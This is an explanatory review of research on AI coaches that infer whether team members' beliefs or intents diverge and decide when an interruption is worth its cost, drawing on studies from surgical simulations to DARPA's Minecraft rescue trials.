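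Suppose the manager has booked a stand at the fair, so the system can treat the manager's belief as settled. It starts with a probability of 0.8 that the designer has the fair in mind too. The designer then orders an unpainted casing. Someone preparing for a fair might do that with probability 0.3, perhaps to save money, and someone preparing a test with probability 0.9. The probability that the two are aligned becomes

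(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24/0.42 ≈ 0.57

If the designer orders a second unpainted part, the same calculation starting from 0.57 lowers the probability of alignment to 0.31, so misalignment is now more likely than alignment. Each order divides the odds of alignment by three, from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 3 and then 4 to 9.

The inference is only reliable if the 0.3 likelihood is accurate. Suppose this designer orders nearly all parts unpainted because a local workshop sprays them afterwards. The true likelihood is then 0.9 under both beliefs, so the orders don't help distinguish between the beliefs, and the probability should stay at 0.8. A system that still uses 0.3 will lower it to 0.31 after two unpainted orders in a row, which will happen 81% of the time, and will report a misalignment that doesn't exist. More data makes the error worse, since a third unpainted order lowers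 the probability to 0.13.

The system can also mistakenly count one piece of evidence twice. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that each order is a separate decision, given what the designer believes. If both parts were on one shopping list, the right answer is closer to 0.57 than to 0.31.

Developers have tried several ways to get the likelihoods. Seo, Shah and colleagues wrote them by hand in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021). Soares and colleagues, who built the Minecraft test with the swapped marker keys, estimated them from recorded missions. The AI coach in *Socratic* (2025) learns how team members behave from practice sessions that a person has partly labelled with the members' intentions.

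A newer approach is to use a language model. In *AutoToM* (2025), the model proposes a small set of plausible beliefs and estimates the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then to rate how well each prediction fits what the person did. This saves a great deal of work and handles situations nobody planned for. But a language model's predictions are based on people in general, so they can't account for the local paint workshop unless someone mentions it.

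### Comparing the members

The simplest method, used by Seo and colleagues, is to pick the most probable belief for each person and report a misalignment if the picks differ. This ignores how uncertain each pick is. If the system is 60% sure that each of two people has testing in mind, the picks match, but the chance that the two people agree is only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. With five people and 80% confidence in each, the picks also match, but the chance that all five agree is about 33%.

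A more careful system would keep a probability for every combination of beliefs, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each of n members may hold any of m beliefs, there are mⁿ combinations, so three players with two possible keys have 8, and five people who each suspect one of five culprits have 3,125. If the beliefs concern ten yes-or-no facts, five people have 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion, not counting what each person thinks the others believe.

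The usual remedy is to treat the members as independent, as Seo and colleagues do. The system can then update each person separately, so it needs only 5 × 5 = 25 probabilities for the culprit example. But, as with the three drivers, separate records leave out how the members' choices are related, so the system can't express the natural expectation that teammates probably agree, whatever they agree on. If it has no idea whether the designer is thinking of testing or the fair, and no idea about the manager either, the chance of agreement under independence is 50%. To get it up to 80%, the system would have to start out 89% sure of which purpose each of them has in mind.

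### Four models

The four models in the table infer different things. Seo and colleagues estimate each member's understanding of a surgical procedure. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) gives each person a software agent that models that person and the teammates they talk to. Soares and colleagues add a variable for the team as a whole. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) models what one person knows about a kitchen shared with a robot.

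| Model | Data | Baseline | Result | Real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 300 simulated runs of each of two surgical tasks | None | Caught 76.8% and 75.9% of misalignments from partial runs | No |
| Westby and Riedl | Chats of 29 teams of five | 46.6%, from starting clues alone | Matched 79.7% of people's answers | Yes, from recordings |
| Soares and colleagues | 52 missions by teams of three | 33%, by chance | Found the player with the odd key in 65% | Yes, from recordings |
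| Kolb and Feigh | 30 people, each paired with a robot | Hand-written rules, compared with GPT-4 | Both agreed with roughly 50–75% of players' answers | Yes, from recordings |

In the first task that Seo and colleagues simulated, a trainee anaesthetist gives protamine, a drug that reverses the blood thinner heparin. Protamine must be given slowly because some patients react badly to it. Heparin is always given all at once, so an inexperienced trainee may assume that protamine is too. A sterile drape hides the trainee's actions from the surgeon. By the time the surgeon asked for the drug, before any harm was done, the system had identified 119 of the 155 trainees who had the wrong plan.

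Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms among the 145 trainees with the right plan. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. But about half of the trainees in their simulation had the wrong plan, and the share is hopefully much lower in a hospital. If one trainee in twenty had the wrong plan, the same error rates would produce about eleven false alarms for every correct one.

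In the second task, a nurse asks a colleague to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the system can detect the request but not which item the nurse asked for. It caught 75.9% of misunderstandings within five steps of the request and 98.5% after observing the full run, when a warning is of little use for that delivery. In both tasks, the system interpreted behaviour using the same rules that generated it, so its likelihoods were all correct and these are best-case results.

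Westby and Riedl used a hidden profile task, a group decision in which members can find the best option only by pooling facts they hold privately. Teams of five had to identify an art thief from five suspects. Each person had one shared clue and one private clue, and could chat with some or all of the others for five minutes. Each person was also assigned a software agent that read the same messages they did. The agent kept one set of probabilities for what its own person believed (the ego model) and another for each teammate who wrote to that person (the alter models). To predict the person's answer, it multiplied these together after raising the alter models to a power α between 0 (ignore the teammates) and 1 (count each teammate as much as the person).

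Westby and Riedl report how often their agent solved the puzzle and how often it predicted a person's answer, right or wrong. Only the second measures how well it inferred what people were thinking. One version named the right thief 77.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the people. The version tuned to predict people's answers matched 79.7% of them. When Westby and Riedl fitted each version to the data in the same way, adding the alter models raised agreement with people's answers only from 73.0% to 75.1%, although the overall statistical fit improved clearly.

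The agents also had help from the researchers, who coded each message by hand as a strong or weak yes or no about a suspect and dropped the ambiguous ones. A message like "It might be #4" nearly states a belief outright, which teammates with a hidden misunderstanding rarely do. In a simulation, but not with live teams, Westby and Riedl then let each agent pass on the message that would bring a teammate's apparent beliefs closest to those of the person it was paired with. Accuracy reached 82.1%, compared with 79.0% when the agents passed on messages at random.

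Soares and colleagues model the team's key separately from each player's own, so their system has two possible explanations for every marker. In one mission, the system first chose the wrong explanation, then corrected itself as the same player placed more markers. It knew that exactly one player had a different key, an advantage few real systems would have. Soares and colleagues had no record of which key the team had adopted, so they could check the system's estimates of who had received which key but not its estimate of the team's key.

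They also asked people to watch 12 more missions and guess. The system was right in 41% and the observers in 33%, a difference of about one mission. Some of the system's mistakes came from a wrong likelihood, as in the paint example. One player used marker 2 to keep track of rooms full of rubble, and the system took this as a sign of the other key because there were no victims nearby.

Kolb and Feigh's method uses two maps instead of Bayesian updating. The robot records where the ingredients and dishes are in one map, and copies into the other whatever the person could have seen from where they stood. Hand-written rules or GPT-4 then use the second map to predict how the person would answer questions such as where the nearest tomato is. The researchers paused the game every 30 seconds to ask the player these questions. GPT-4 did about as well as the rules, without needing a rule written for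 each question.

Agreement between the predicted answers and the players' answers was roughly 50–75%, but the true state of the kitchen matched the players' answers about as well. Players soon saw most changes that mattered, so a record of what they could have seen was nearly the same as the true state. Their mistakes came from not noticing, misunderstanding or forgetting, which the model didn't cover.

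Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a simulated house where someone had rearranged most of the objects, in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. The robot estimated where the person believed each object was, with an average error of about 0.36 metres. But the person was also simulated and had perfect perception, so the result doesn't address the forgetting that caused problems in the kitchen.

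### Silence and quiet agreement

Silence stays ambiguous under Bayes' rule when it is about equally likely whatever the teammates believe. The designer and manager won't discuss the prototype's purpose if they agree about it or if they disagree without knowing it, so their silence barely changes the probability that they agree.

A system can learn from silence only if someone assumes that silence is more or less common when teammates see the task differently. In the protamine task, Seo and colleagues assumed that trainees who communicate more are less likely to have the wrong plan, and how much the trainee talked was the main clue available before the surgeon's request. That assumption may be reasonable for trainees, but it could cause false alarms in an experienced team that coordinates well without talking.

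Brief agreement is nearly as difficult to interpret. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) warns that people readily take silence for agreement and that apparent acceptance can hide a misunderstanding. Machines have trouble recognising even real acceptance. *TRACE* (VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows the speech, pointing and gaze of three people using a balance to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The system sorts what they say into open questions, evidence and agreed facts.

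VanderHoeven and colleagues compared the system's lists with human annotations, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The system scored between 0.35 and 0.74 for open questions. For agreed facts, it scored 0 in three of the four groups and 0.21 in the other. In two of the groups, it often failed to recognise that someone had accepted a claim, so correct claims stayed on the list of evidence. Even with corrected transcripts, the best group scored only 0.25, so bad speech recognition was not the main cause. The system uses small, fast components because it has to run live, and a larger model might do better. However, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, found that large language models also had difficulty following what a group had established. In their study, groups of four built a Lego structure after three members had each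 seen a different side of it.

### Discrepancies in dialogue

Because language models can process ordinary conversation, researchers have begun using them to track each teammate's beliefs line by line. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) used six recorded dialogues in which a searcher explored a building while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions over an audio link. After each of the 1,142 utterances, three language models wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two people did the same after watching video from the searcher's head camera, and the models' answers were compared with theirs.

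Kowalyshyn and Scheutz sort discrepancies into four types. The examples here come from their later paper, *Are you with me?* (2026), which applies the types to differences between teammates:

- **Contradiction:** a team leader believes that a wing will collapse in 30 minutes, and the safety officer believes it is stable for two hours.
- **Omission:** a specialist knows that people need special gear near a chemical spill, and the leader does not.
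- **False belief:** the navigator places missing hikers three miles north when they are three miles south.
- **Unsupported belief:** a searcher reports tapping sounds that nothing confirms or rules out.

In the 2025 study, the language models often added beliefs without evidence. People who had only the transcript did this much less, but also made many mistakes about what the searcher and director believed. The models' errors clustered where someone referred to a location or stumbled over their words. The exact counts are less reliable because language models also did the comparing. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, 72.5% to 87.6% of the discrepancies reported in the models' versions were correct, compared with only 52.4% of those reported in the human version. The three models, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones.

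Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) studied 20 pairs playing a video game in which one partner had written descriptions of the targets and the other had the binoculars. They counted 1,447 discrepancies over four rounds, mostly omissions. A pair's average count in the first three rounds correlated at 0.56 with its count in the fourth. This could help spot teams in trouble, but they point out that it may only mean some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. To check the detector in that paper, they compared just two teams. The one with more discrepancies scored 5 points out of 19, and the other scored 8.

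The large share of omissions also needs careful interpretation, because many omissions in a team of specialists result from the division of labour. A contradiction is a much better sign that two people are about to act in conflicting ways.

### Asking people separately

No one can observe a person's true mental model, so every accuracy figure here compares an inference with a substitute. Soares and colleagues used the key they had handed out, but a player may have stopped following it. Westby and Riedl used a final answer, and Kolb and Feigh used replies to questions that interrupted the game. An outside observer can also know too much. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, studied conversations between people with slightly different maps. They had a language model label what the speaker meant and the listener understood in about 13,000 references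 to landmarks. The labels showed few outright misunderstandings, but the model could see both maps. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) reports a concern that such a labeller may underestimate how much each person doesn't know.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a partial solution to this problem in *Illusion of Alignment*, which studies conversations where people agree but still have different things in mind. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version written for the language Lua, but the engineer spends the week on the modern PyTorch. The transcript contains no sign of the misunderstanding. Earlier work such as *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) looked for "conversational friction", the detours people take when they notice that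 they have misunderstood each other, but this conversation has none.

Liu and colleagues' system uses the transcript and the participants' job descriptions to write a few multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. If the lead and the engineer choose different versions of Torch, both can see that they disagree. The model only has to identify where they might differ, because their answers show whether they do.

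Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from generated conversations with disagreements planted in advance, and had another model play the participants. They scored the questions by F1, which penalises both missed disagreements and useless questions. GPT-5.4 scored 32.2% when asked to list the hidden disagreements and 49.5% when it wrote questions. IoA-Prober-8B, a much smaller model they trained for the task, scored 51.8%, which is not a statistically significant improvement on GPT-5.4. When they gave GPT-5.4 the participants' private goals and assumptions, its score rose to 82.0%. The same information raised the score of the small model's untrained version from 28.0% to 75.8%. So the main obstacle was missing information, and better reasoning about the transcript alone may not help much.

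Liu and colleagues then tried the method on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. The trained model's questions revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed were real and had not come up, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. Participants accepted 94.5% of the differences the trained model's questions revealed. This is the most convincing evidence so far that a machine can find hidden misalignment in real teams. However, a multiple-choice question can push people to take a position on something they had never considered, and they may then believe they had disagreed all along. The study also didn't measure whether the meetings led to better work.

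The method takes people's time, and the answers could be awkward if the wrong people saw them. Liu and colleagues advise against using it to monitor staff without their knowledge or to inform performance reviews, since the model's inferences about someone's private aims are conjecture. They recommend that everyone consent beforehand and see the results, and that a team treat a split answer as a reason to talk. One question about what the prototype is for would probably be enough for the designer and the manager.

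## When should an AI coach interrupt a team at work?

An AI coach watches a team and advises it without doing the task itself, and it constantly has to decide whether to speak up. If it correctly infers that the designer and the manager have different plans for the prototype, a short message could prevent a wrong order when the designer is about to phone the supplier. The message would mostly be a nuisance while the designer is presenting to a client, and it would be too late to help once the casing has arrived. Researchers use the term "intervention" for any message or action by which the coach tries to change how the team works.

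### Is the correction worth the interruption?

Suppose that correcting a misalignment gains a team 10 points and any interruption loses it 4. If an AI coach estimates a 60% chance of misalignment, the expected gain from interrupting is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, which is more than 4, so it interrupts. At a 30% chance, the expected gain is only 3 points, so it stays silent. At 40%, the expected gain equals the loss.

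Whether an AI coach should interrupt depends as much on the stakes as on the chance that it is right. In a hospital, the system that looked for trainees with the wrong plan for protamine might produce eleven false alarms for every correct one, so each warning would have a one in twelve chance of being right. If an interruption does 4 units of harm, such a warning is worthwhile only when a correction does more than 48 units of good. The benefit is easily that large if a patient could die, but staff may ignore a correct warning after eleven false ones.

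### From recordings to advice

*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) turned this kind of comparison into a working method. In one of its examples, a police officer and a firefighter have to rescue people at several sites during a flood. More than half of the people are in a mall behind two broken bridges. Repairing either bridge is enough to reach them, but the repair takes both rescuers. Each rescuer can see the other only when they are close together or at a landmark. The coach can observe the whole map, but not what either rescuer intends.

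The method starts with recordings of teams doing the task, which show where everyone was and what they did at each moment. Some recordings also have labels for what each member intended, such as which bridge they were heading for. Labelling is slow, so Seo and colleagues tested the coach with labels on only 30% of their 500 recordings per task.

A program is then trained on the recordings by imitation learning, which means it learns to act as the people in them did, without being given a score to maximise. The aim is to predict the team, not replace it. The algorithm comes from *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022). For each member, it learns how likely each action is, given the situation and the member's intent, and how likely that intent is to change.

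When the recordings are labelled with people's intents, learning is mostly counting. If officers heading for the first bridge turned left at a junction on 18 of 20 labelled occasions, the learned probability of turning left is about 0.9. For unlabelled recordings, the algorithm guesses the intents from its current estimates, updates the estimates from those guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. It can also learn from bad teamwork. If two rescuers go to different bridges, it can treat each as competently pursuing a different target instead of concluding that people repair bridges by splitting up.

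During a new task, the coach infers each member's current intent by Bayesian updating, as in the earlier examples. It then uses the learned model to forecast how many people the team will rescue given those intents, and given every other combination of intents. The model covers how intents change, so each forecast allows for a member changing target unprompted. Suppose the coach forecasts three rescues if the members go to different bridges and six if both go to the first. A correction would then gain three rescues.

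The coach speaks if

g(x\*) − g(x̂) > c + δ

where x̂ is the inferred combination of intents, x\* is the best combination, g is the forecast for each, c is the cost of interrupting and δ is an extra margin. A larger δ makes the coach quieter. When it does speak, it recommends x\*. Seo and colleagues suggest choosing the margin by trying out different values on simulated teams.

This rule is cruder than the illustration because it treats the most probable intents as certain. At a 45% chance of misalignment, the expected gain in the illustration is 4.5 points, enough to justify speaking, but the coach would treat the team as aligned and stay silent. At 60%, it would count the full 10 points instead of 6, and would speak even if interrupting lowered the score by 9 points. Seo and colleagues tried two variants that use the probabilities. In one, the coach stays silent unless it is confident enough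 about the intents. In the other, it checks whether each possible combination of intents favors speaking and weights the results by probability. No version was clearly the best.

The tests used four simulated tasks, three with two-member teams and one with a three-member team. The coach inferred intents correctly more than 80% of the time in two tasks and about 60% of the time in the other two. With a suitable margin, coached teams did better than uncoached ones in all four tasks, with relatively few interventions. Telling every member what to do at every step earned the most reward, but it also brought a much larger total penalty for interruptions. All the team members were artificial agents that always followed the advice, so the tests did not show how people react to a coach.

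### Socratic's experiment with people

*Socratic* applied the method to people two years later. Its stated aim is to improve human teamwork, but every team in its experiments consisted of one person and one simulated robot.

The participants played two games online. In Movers, the person and the robot have to carry three heavy boxes to a truck, and each box takes both of them. In Flood, the rescue task, the team has 30 moves to save seven people. In both games the teammates can see only part of the map and can't talk. Forty people first played each game four times while reporting where they were heading, then watched a replay and corrected their reports. This gave the coach 160 recordings per game to learn from.

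Another 60 people then played three scored rounds of each game, half with the coach and half without. When the coach found a plan that was better by a large enough margin, it paused the game, circled the recommended target in red and waited for the player to click a button. Players could ignore the advice.

| Game | Average score with coach | Average score without | Average interventions | Rating of the coach (1 to 5) |
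|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 | 3.81 |
| Flood | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 3.28 |

Both differences in score are statistically significant. The Movers score is 150 minus the number of moves, minus one point for each interruption, so coached teams took fewer than 60 moves on average and uncoached teams about 71. Scores also varied much less with the coach (a standard deviation of 8.4 versus 21.7), which suggests that the coach helped largely by preventing very bad rounds. In Flood, coached teams saved slightly less than one extra person per round.

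This is good evidence that the advice was useful, but weak evidence that the coach could identify when an interruption was worthwhile. The researchers set the penalty for interrupting at one move in Movers and nothing in Flood. The game also paused while the player read the message, whereas a surgeon's patient would keep bleeding during an interruption. The coach could see the whole map, so its advice contained information about the robot that the player often couldn't get otherwise. A radio link between teammates might have worked as well. Separating the effect of good timing from the effect of the information would require a third group that received similar advice at random moments.

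Players responded positively to 78% of the statements about the coach in Movers and 58% in Flood. The only statement for which positive answers did not outnumber negative ones was that its suggestions in Flood were timely. One participant complained that late advice had wasted a few moves. Coached players scored higher than uncoached players but gave similar ratings to how fluently their team worked, so they may not have noticed much difference in the teamwork.

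The researchers hope to use such a coach in surgery. MRCAS Lab's *An AI Coach for Enhancing Teamwork in the Cardiac Operating Room* describes a project to monitor surgeons, anaesthesiologists, nurses and the perfusionists who run the heart-lung machine, and to give them feedback based on data from several kinds of sensor. The lab lists publications on measuring teamwork and workload, but no trial of live coaching.

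### Teams that work differently

A coach trained on recordings can misjudge a team that uses a good strategy the recordings don't include. In Flood, the coach assumes that each rescuer is always heading for one of the rescue sites. A sensible officer might go to a landmark first to see where the firefighter is. That intent isn't on the coach's list, so the coach would interpret the trip as a move toward one of the sites and might interrupt a plan that was about to solve the problem. Bayes' rule only compares the listed intents with one another, so the coach could assign a high probability to a wrong one. A safer design would also check whether any listed intent explains the behaviour reasonably well, and stay silent if none does.

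The forecasts have a related weakness because they depend on how well the learned model can carry out each plan. In Flood, simulated players driven by *Socratic*'s learned model completed the City Hall rescue within 20 moves in 88% of attempts, but the campsite rescue in only 38%. If real players are better than the model at reaching the campsite, the coach will undervalue plans that involve going there.

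Seo and Unhelkar (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* that expert teams often do the same job in several ways. Most methods for imitating teams assume that all the recordings come from teams following one joint strategy. The 2022 algorithm can represent different strategies, but it struggles with large tasks and suffers from compounding errors. A small wrong prediction leads to a situation unlike the recordings, which makes the next prediction worse. Their newer algorithm reduces this problem and allows for team members who see only part of the situation. But it still needs a list of possible subtasks in advance, and they evaluated it as a model of team behaviour, not as part of a coach.

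Team size is another obstacle, because each added member multiplies the possible combinations of intents, just as with beliefs. The two-person games also leave out much of what makes larger teams hard to advise. In a team of five, for example, a message can help one member while distracting the other four.

### The option of waiting

The coach's rule compares speaking now with not speaking at all, but the coach could also wait and speak later. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, the coach will know for certain in a minute whether the team is misaligned, but a correction will then be worth 8 instead of 10. At a 60% chance of misalignment, speaking now gains 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. Waiting gains 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 2.4, because the coach then interrupts only if the team is misaligned. If the late correction were worth only 7, waiting would gain 1.8, and the coach should speak at once.

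Language models seem to make this comparison very rarely. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people held 35 typed group conversations about research or travel and event plans. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, and marked the best moment and the range of acceptable moments for each. Everyone agreed on at least one acceptable moment for 77% of the messages, but on the best moment for only 30%.

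Fifteen models then had to decide when to send the messages. When they could see the whole conversation, they chose a moment that at least one participant found acceptable in 92.7% of cases. This fell to 50.5% when they saw the conversation one turn at a time, as they would in real use. In 46.4% of cases they spoke before any participant would have wanted the message, and in 1.0% they spoke too late for every participant. People from outside the groups also found the turn-by-turn task difficult, but they spoke too early less often, in 39.7% of cases.

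Wang and colleagues examined the reasoning of the 13 models for which it was visible. In 92.8% of cases the model justified speaking by arguing that the message was relevant, though a relevant message can still come ten turns too early. In 0.14% of cases it explicitly weighed waiting for a later moment. Wang and colleagues trace the idea of weighing help against interruption to a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, so a lack of theory doesn't explain why the models rarely do it. However, the test favors waiting, because participants picked the best moments after they knew how the conversation had gone. It also can't show whether a message at the preferred moment would have improved the discussion.

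Waiting also gives people in a group time to correct themselves, which they often do. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that listens to a meeting about a shared document and speaks up when someone misstates a fact or the group lacks one. It normally waits until the problem has lasted two turns, and stays silent if the group fixes it first. In generated conversations, it stayed silent after 97% of the group's own corrections. Without the wait and the check for corrections, it spoke before the group could correct itself 80% of the time.

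But waiting also caused it to miss false statements. It failed to correct 166 in those conversations, including 44 that it put off for one more turn and never came back to.

Oh and colleagues also tried the agent in 14 live video meetings with 23 people, where a researcher led the discussion and planted errors. It acted on 52 of the 84 errors, and participants corrected another 10 before it did. It made 85% of its decisions to intervene within two turns of the problem. In one meeting it answered a point after the conversation had moved on, because it doesn't track changes of topic.

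### Making interruptions cheaper

A coach can also speak more often if each interruption disrupts the team less. In some parts of the live meetings, the agent raised a virtual hand and waited for the leader's permission. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred the agent to speak directly, and eight said it depended on the situation. The typical wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and some requests expired without an answer. Everyone had tried direct speech first, so participants may have preferred hand-raising partly because they were used to the agent by then.

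A display that people can glance at interrupts even less. In *Are We On Track?*, Chen, Scott and colleagues (2025) used recordings of real meetings to show 15 employees of a technology company two ways of keeping a discussion on its goals. One was a sidebar that linked each topic to a goal, and the other was a question that popped up when the discussion drifted. The participants found the sidebar less disruptive. The question was better at making people stop and reconsider, but it risked breaking the flow. A sidebar would suit a budget meeting that is gradually drifting off topic, but it would be a poor way to warn someone who is about to inject a drug too fast.

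How disruptive a message is also depends on who receives it. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), pairs of people wrote code with an AI that addressed either both partners or each one separately. The pairs found shared messages less disruptive because personal ones split their attention. They sometimes muted the AI when it interrupted their conversation, and they often ignored unprompted suggestions that didn't fit what they were already discussing. *ProACT* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent should speak to a group only if it has evidence of a breakdown, a message that fits the problem and a good chance of helping the group move forward.

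### Learning from the coach or leaning on it

The cost-benefit rule counts only the reward from the current task. A coach that has to repeat the same correction every round can therefore score as well as one whose team learns to stop needing the correction. The players in *Socratic* never played without the coach after being coached, so their higher scores could come from learning, from following the coach's advice, or both.

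Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, used a different objective for a coach that teaches individual learners to race drones. The coach blends an expert's steering with the learner's, and its reward depends on how well the learner would fly without help, so letting the learner fail can sometimes increase its reward. In a simulator study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches.

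Nobody has shown that this works for teams, where members would have to learn to anticipate one another as well as improve their own skills. A fair test would coach some teams for several rounds, remove the coach, and compare them with teams that had practised alone for the same length of time. A coach with this objective would sometimes let two players in Movers walk toward different boxes so that they learn to check on each other, but in an operating room it should not withhold a warning about protamine so that a trainee can learn.

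## What did DARPA's trials of AI advisers for small teams find?

The coaches described so far advised simulated teams, or one person working with a simulated robot. Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, tried AI coaches, which it called advisers, on hundreds of teams of three people. The advisers watched people play missions in Minecraft and sent them messages, but did none of the work. They did not clearly raise teams' scores, though the comparison was too small to rule out a useful effect.

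### From watching to advising

DARPA's *ASIST* describes the programme's aim as AI that can infer what its human partners want and know, predict what they will need and offer help that fits the situation. Elliott and Sandberg (2021), who presented the programme for DARPA, called this automated coaching.

DARPA's programme began in autumn 2019 and involved 320 people from 31 organisations. Six groups built the AI, six groups of social scientists worked on measuring and explaining teamwork, and one group, led by the company Aptima and Arizona State University, designed the tasks and evaluated the results (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*). The experiments used Minecraft because the pandemic had ruled out working in person and the game was popular and easy to customise, according to Arizona State University's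 *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*.

Before letting the AI advise players, the researchers tested whether it could understand them. In the first study (Huang, 2023), 57 people each searched a building alone. The experimenters had taught some of them what a victim detector's beeps meant, and AI systems and human observers had to infer who had learned what.

In the second study, 64 teams of three played with incomplete maps and the kind of swapped marker keys that Soares and colleagues modelled. Six AI systems and a few human observers predicted each team's final score, inferred which map and which key each player had, and predicted whether a player would enter a marked room. On scales where 1 is perfect, the humans beat guessing by 0.47 on average and the AI systems by 0.35. The AI systems trailed the humans most on the marker keys and the actions that followed from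 them, the tests that depend on spotting a false belief. The comparison is imperfect because the humans watched video with sound, while the AI systems mostly read a log of game events.

The AI systems first gave advice in the third study, in 2022. Arizona State University says the programme recorded 1,160 games, but that figure covers only the fourth study, so the total is higher. Data from the second, third and fourth studies are publicly available in the ASU Library Research Data Repository.

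### The rescue missions

In the third study, each team had 17 minutes, including two for planning, to rescue victims from a partly collapsed building. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, describe the three roles:

- **The medic** was the only player who could identify a victim's injuries and stabilise the victim.
- **The engineer** moved slowly but could clear rubble, and knew which rooms were likely to collapse.
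- **The transporter** moved fastest and could detect from a distance whether a room had a victim in it.

A rescue counted only if the medic stabilised the victim and someone carried the victim to the right exit for that type of injury. A transporter who left before hearing the medic's diagnosis could end up at the wrong exit. For critical victims, a second player also had to stand beside the medic. Players talked over a voice link and could place markers that appeared on a shared map. To test how well the players adapted, the experimenters dropped new rubble in the first mission and disrupted the shared map in the second.

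Of the 113 teams, 15 had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser and 84 had one of six AI advisers, with 14 teams each. The advisers could follow what the players did and saw, but had no information about where undiscovered victims were. They were supposed to help with teamwork, such as sharing information, and not solve the task itself.

### From game events to a message

The game recorded every event, such as a player moving or placing a marker, in a shared data stream. Programs called analytic components turned this stream into measures of teamwork. One from Carnegie Mellon University estimated a team's collective effort and how well its members used their skills. One from Cornell measured trust, including whether players did what teammates asked. One from Gallup estimated who was emerging as a leader, partly from the audio. The advisers used these measures and players' survey answers to choose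 their messages.

*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes an adviser from the University of Southern California that relied entirely on these components. It tracked five aspects of teamwork: handling emotions, coordinating actions, keeping up motivation, monitoring resources and helping teammates. It had no model of the building, the victims or the rescue task.

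The researchers hand-drew a diagram of how these aspects relate to the measures. For example, anxious players make a team less likely to handle emotions well, and a well-coordinated team is more likely to make progress on joint tasks. When a new measurement arrived, the adviser used the diagram to update its estimates about the team by Bayesian inference.

To choose a message, it used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions when the true situation is hidden. The adviser estimates how much each available message would improve teamwork in each situation the team might be in, and weights those estimates by how likely each situation is:

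expected gain from message m = b(s₁)V(s₁, m) + b(s₂)V(s₂, m) + …

Here b(s) is the probability that the team is in situation s, and V(s, m) is the model's predicted improvement from sending m in that situation. Pynadath and colleagues call the method recursive because the software can also place a model of one decision-maker inside its model of another.

Suppose the medic has asked the engineer twice to clear some rubble and the engineer hasn't responded. The adviser can now send a message pointing this out. If the adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that the engineer is neglecting the medic, and the message would improve teamwork by 4 points if so and by 0 otherwise, its expected gain is 2.8 points. Congratulating someone might gain 1 point either way, so the adviser would point out the lack of response.

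The adviser could send seven kinds of message. It could congratulate a player, point out unanswered requests, suggest that someone help a player with many open requests, or ask an idle team whether anything was wrong. It could also say that it was still early enough to explore, or that time was running out. Between missions, it could remind the team of a time when a player had been stuck for a long while.

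This design is weak because the researchers chose the estimated effects themselves, with what they call "significant guesswork". They made the messages' estimated effects positive so that the adviser would send them. The adviser therefore could not detect that a message was useless or annoying. Its goal also included only the five aspects of teamwork, whereas the coach that Seo and colleagues built subtracted a penalty for each interruption.

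Pynadath and colleagues checked whether each problem became less frequent after the adviser mentioned it, but they did not count how often players followed the advice. Failures to respond to a teammate became less frequent in 12 of the 18 missions where the adviser pointed them out. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 18 about 12% of the time. When the adviser suggested helping a player with many open requests, the problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions. In every mission, players completed activities more often after the congratulations than before. However, the adviser could only congratulate someone who had already achieved something, so the "before" period always included the slow start of the mission.

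### Did the advice raise scores?

Pynadath and colleagues report that teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams without one. Teams with the researchers' own AI adviser had the worst scores of any group but the best ratings for collective effort, even compared with the human adviser's teams. This AI adviser sent the fewest messages, and its teams had tended to do worse on game-skill tests before the missions.

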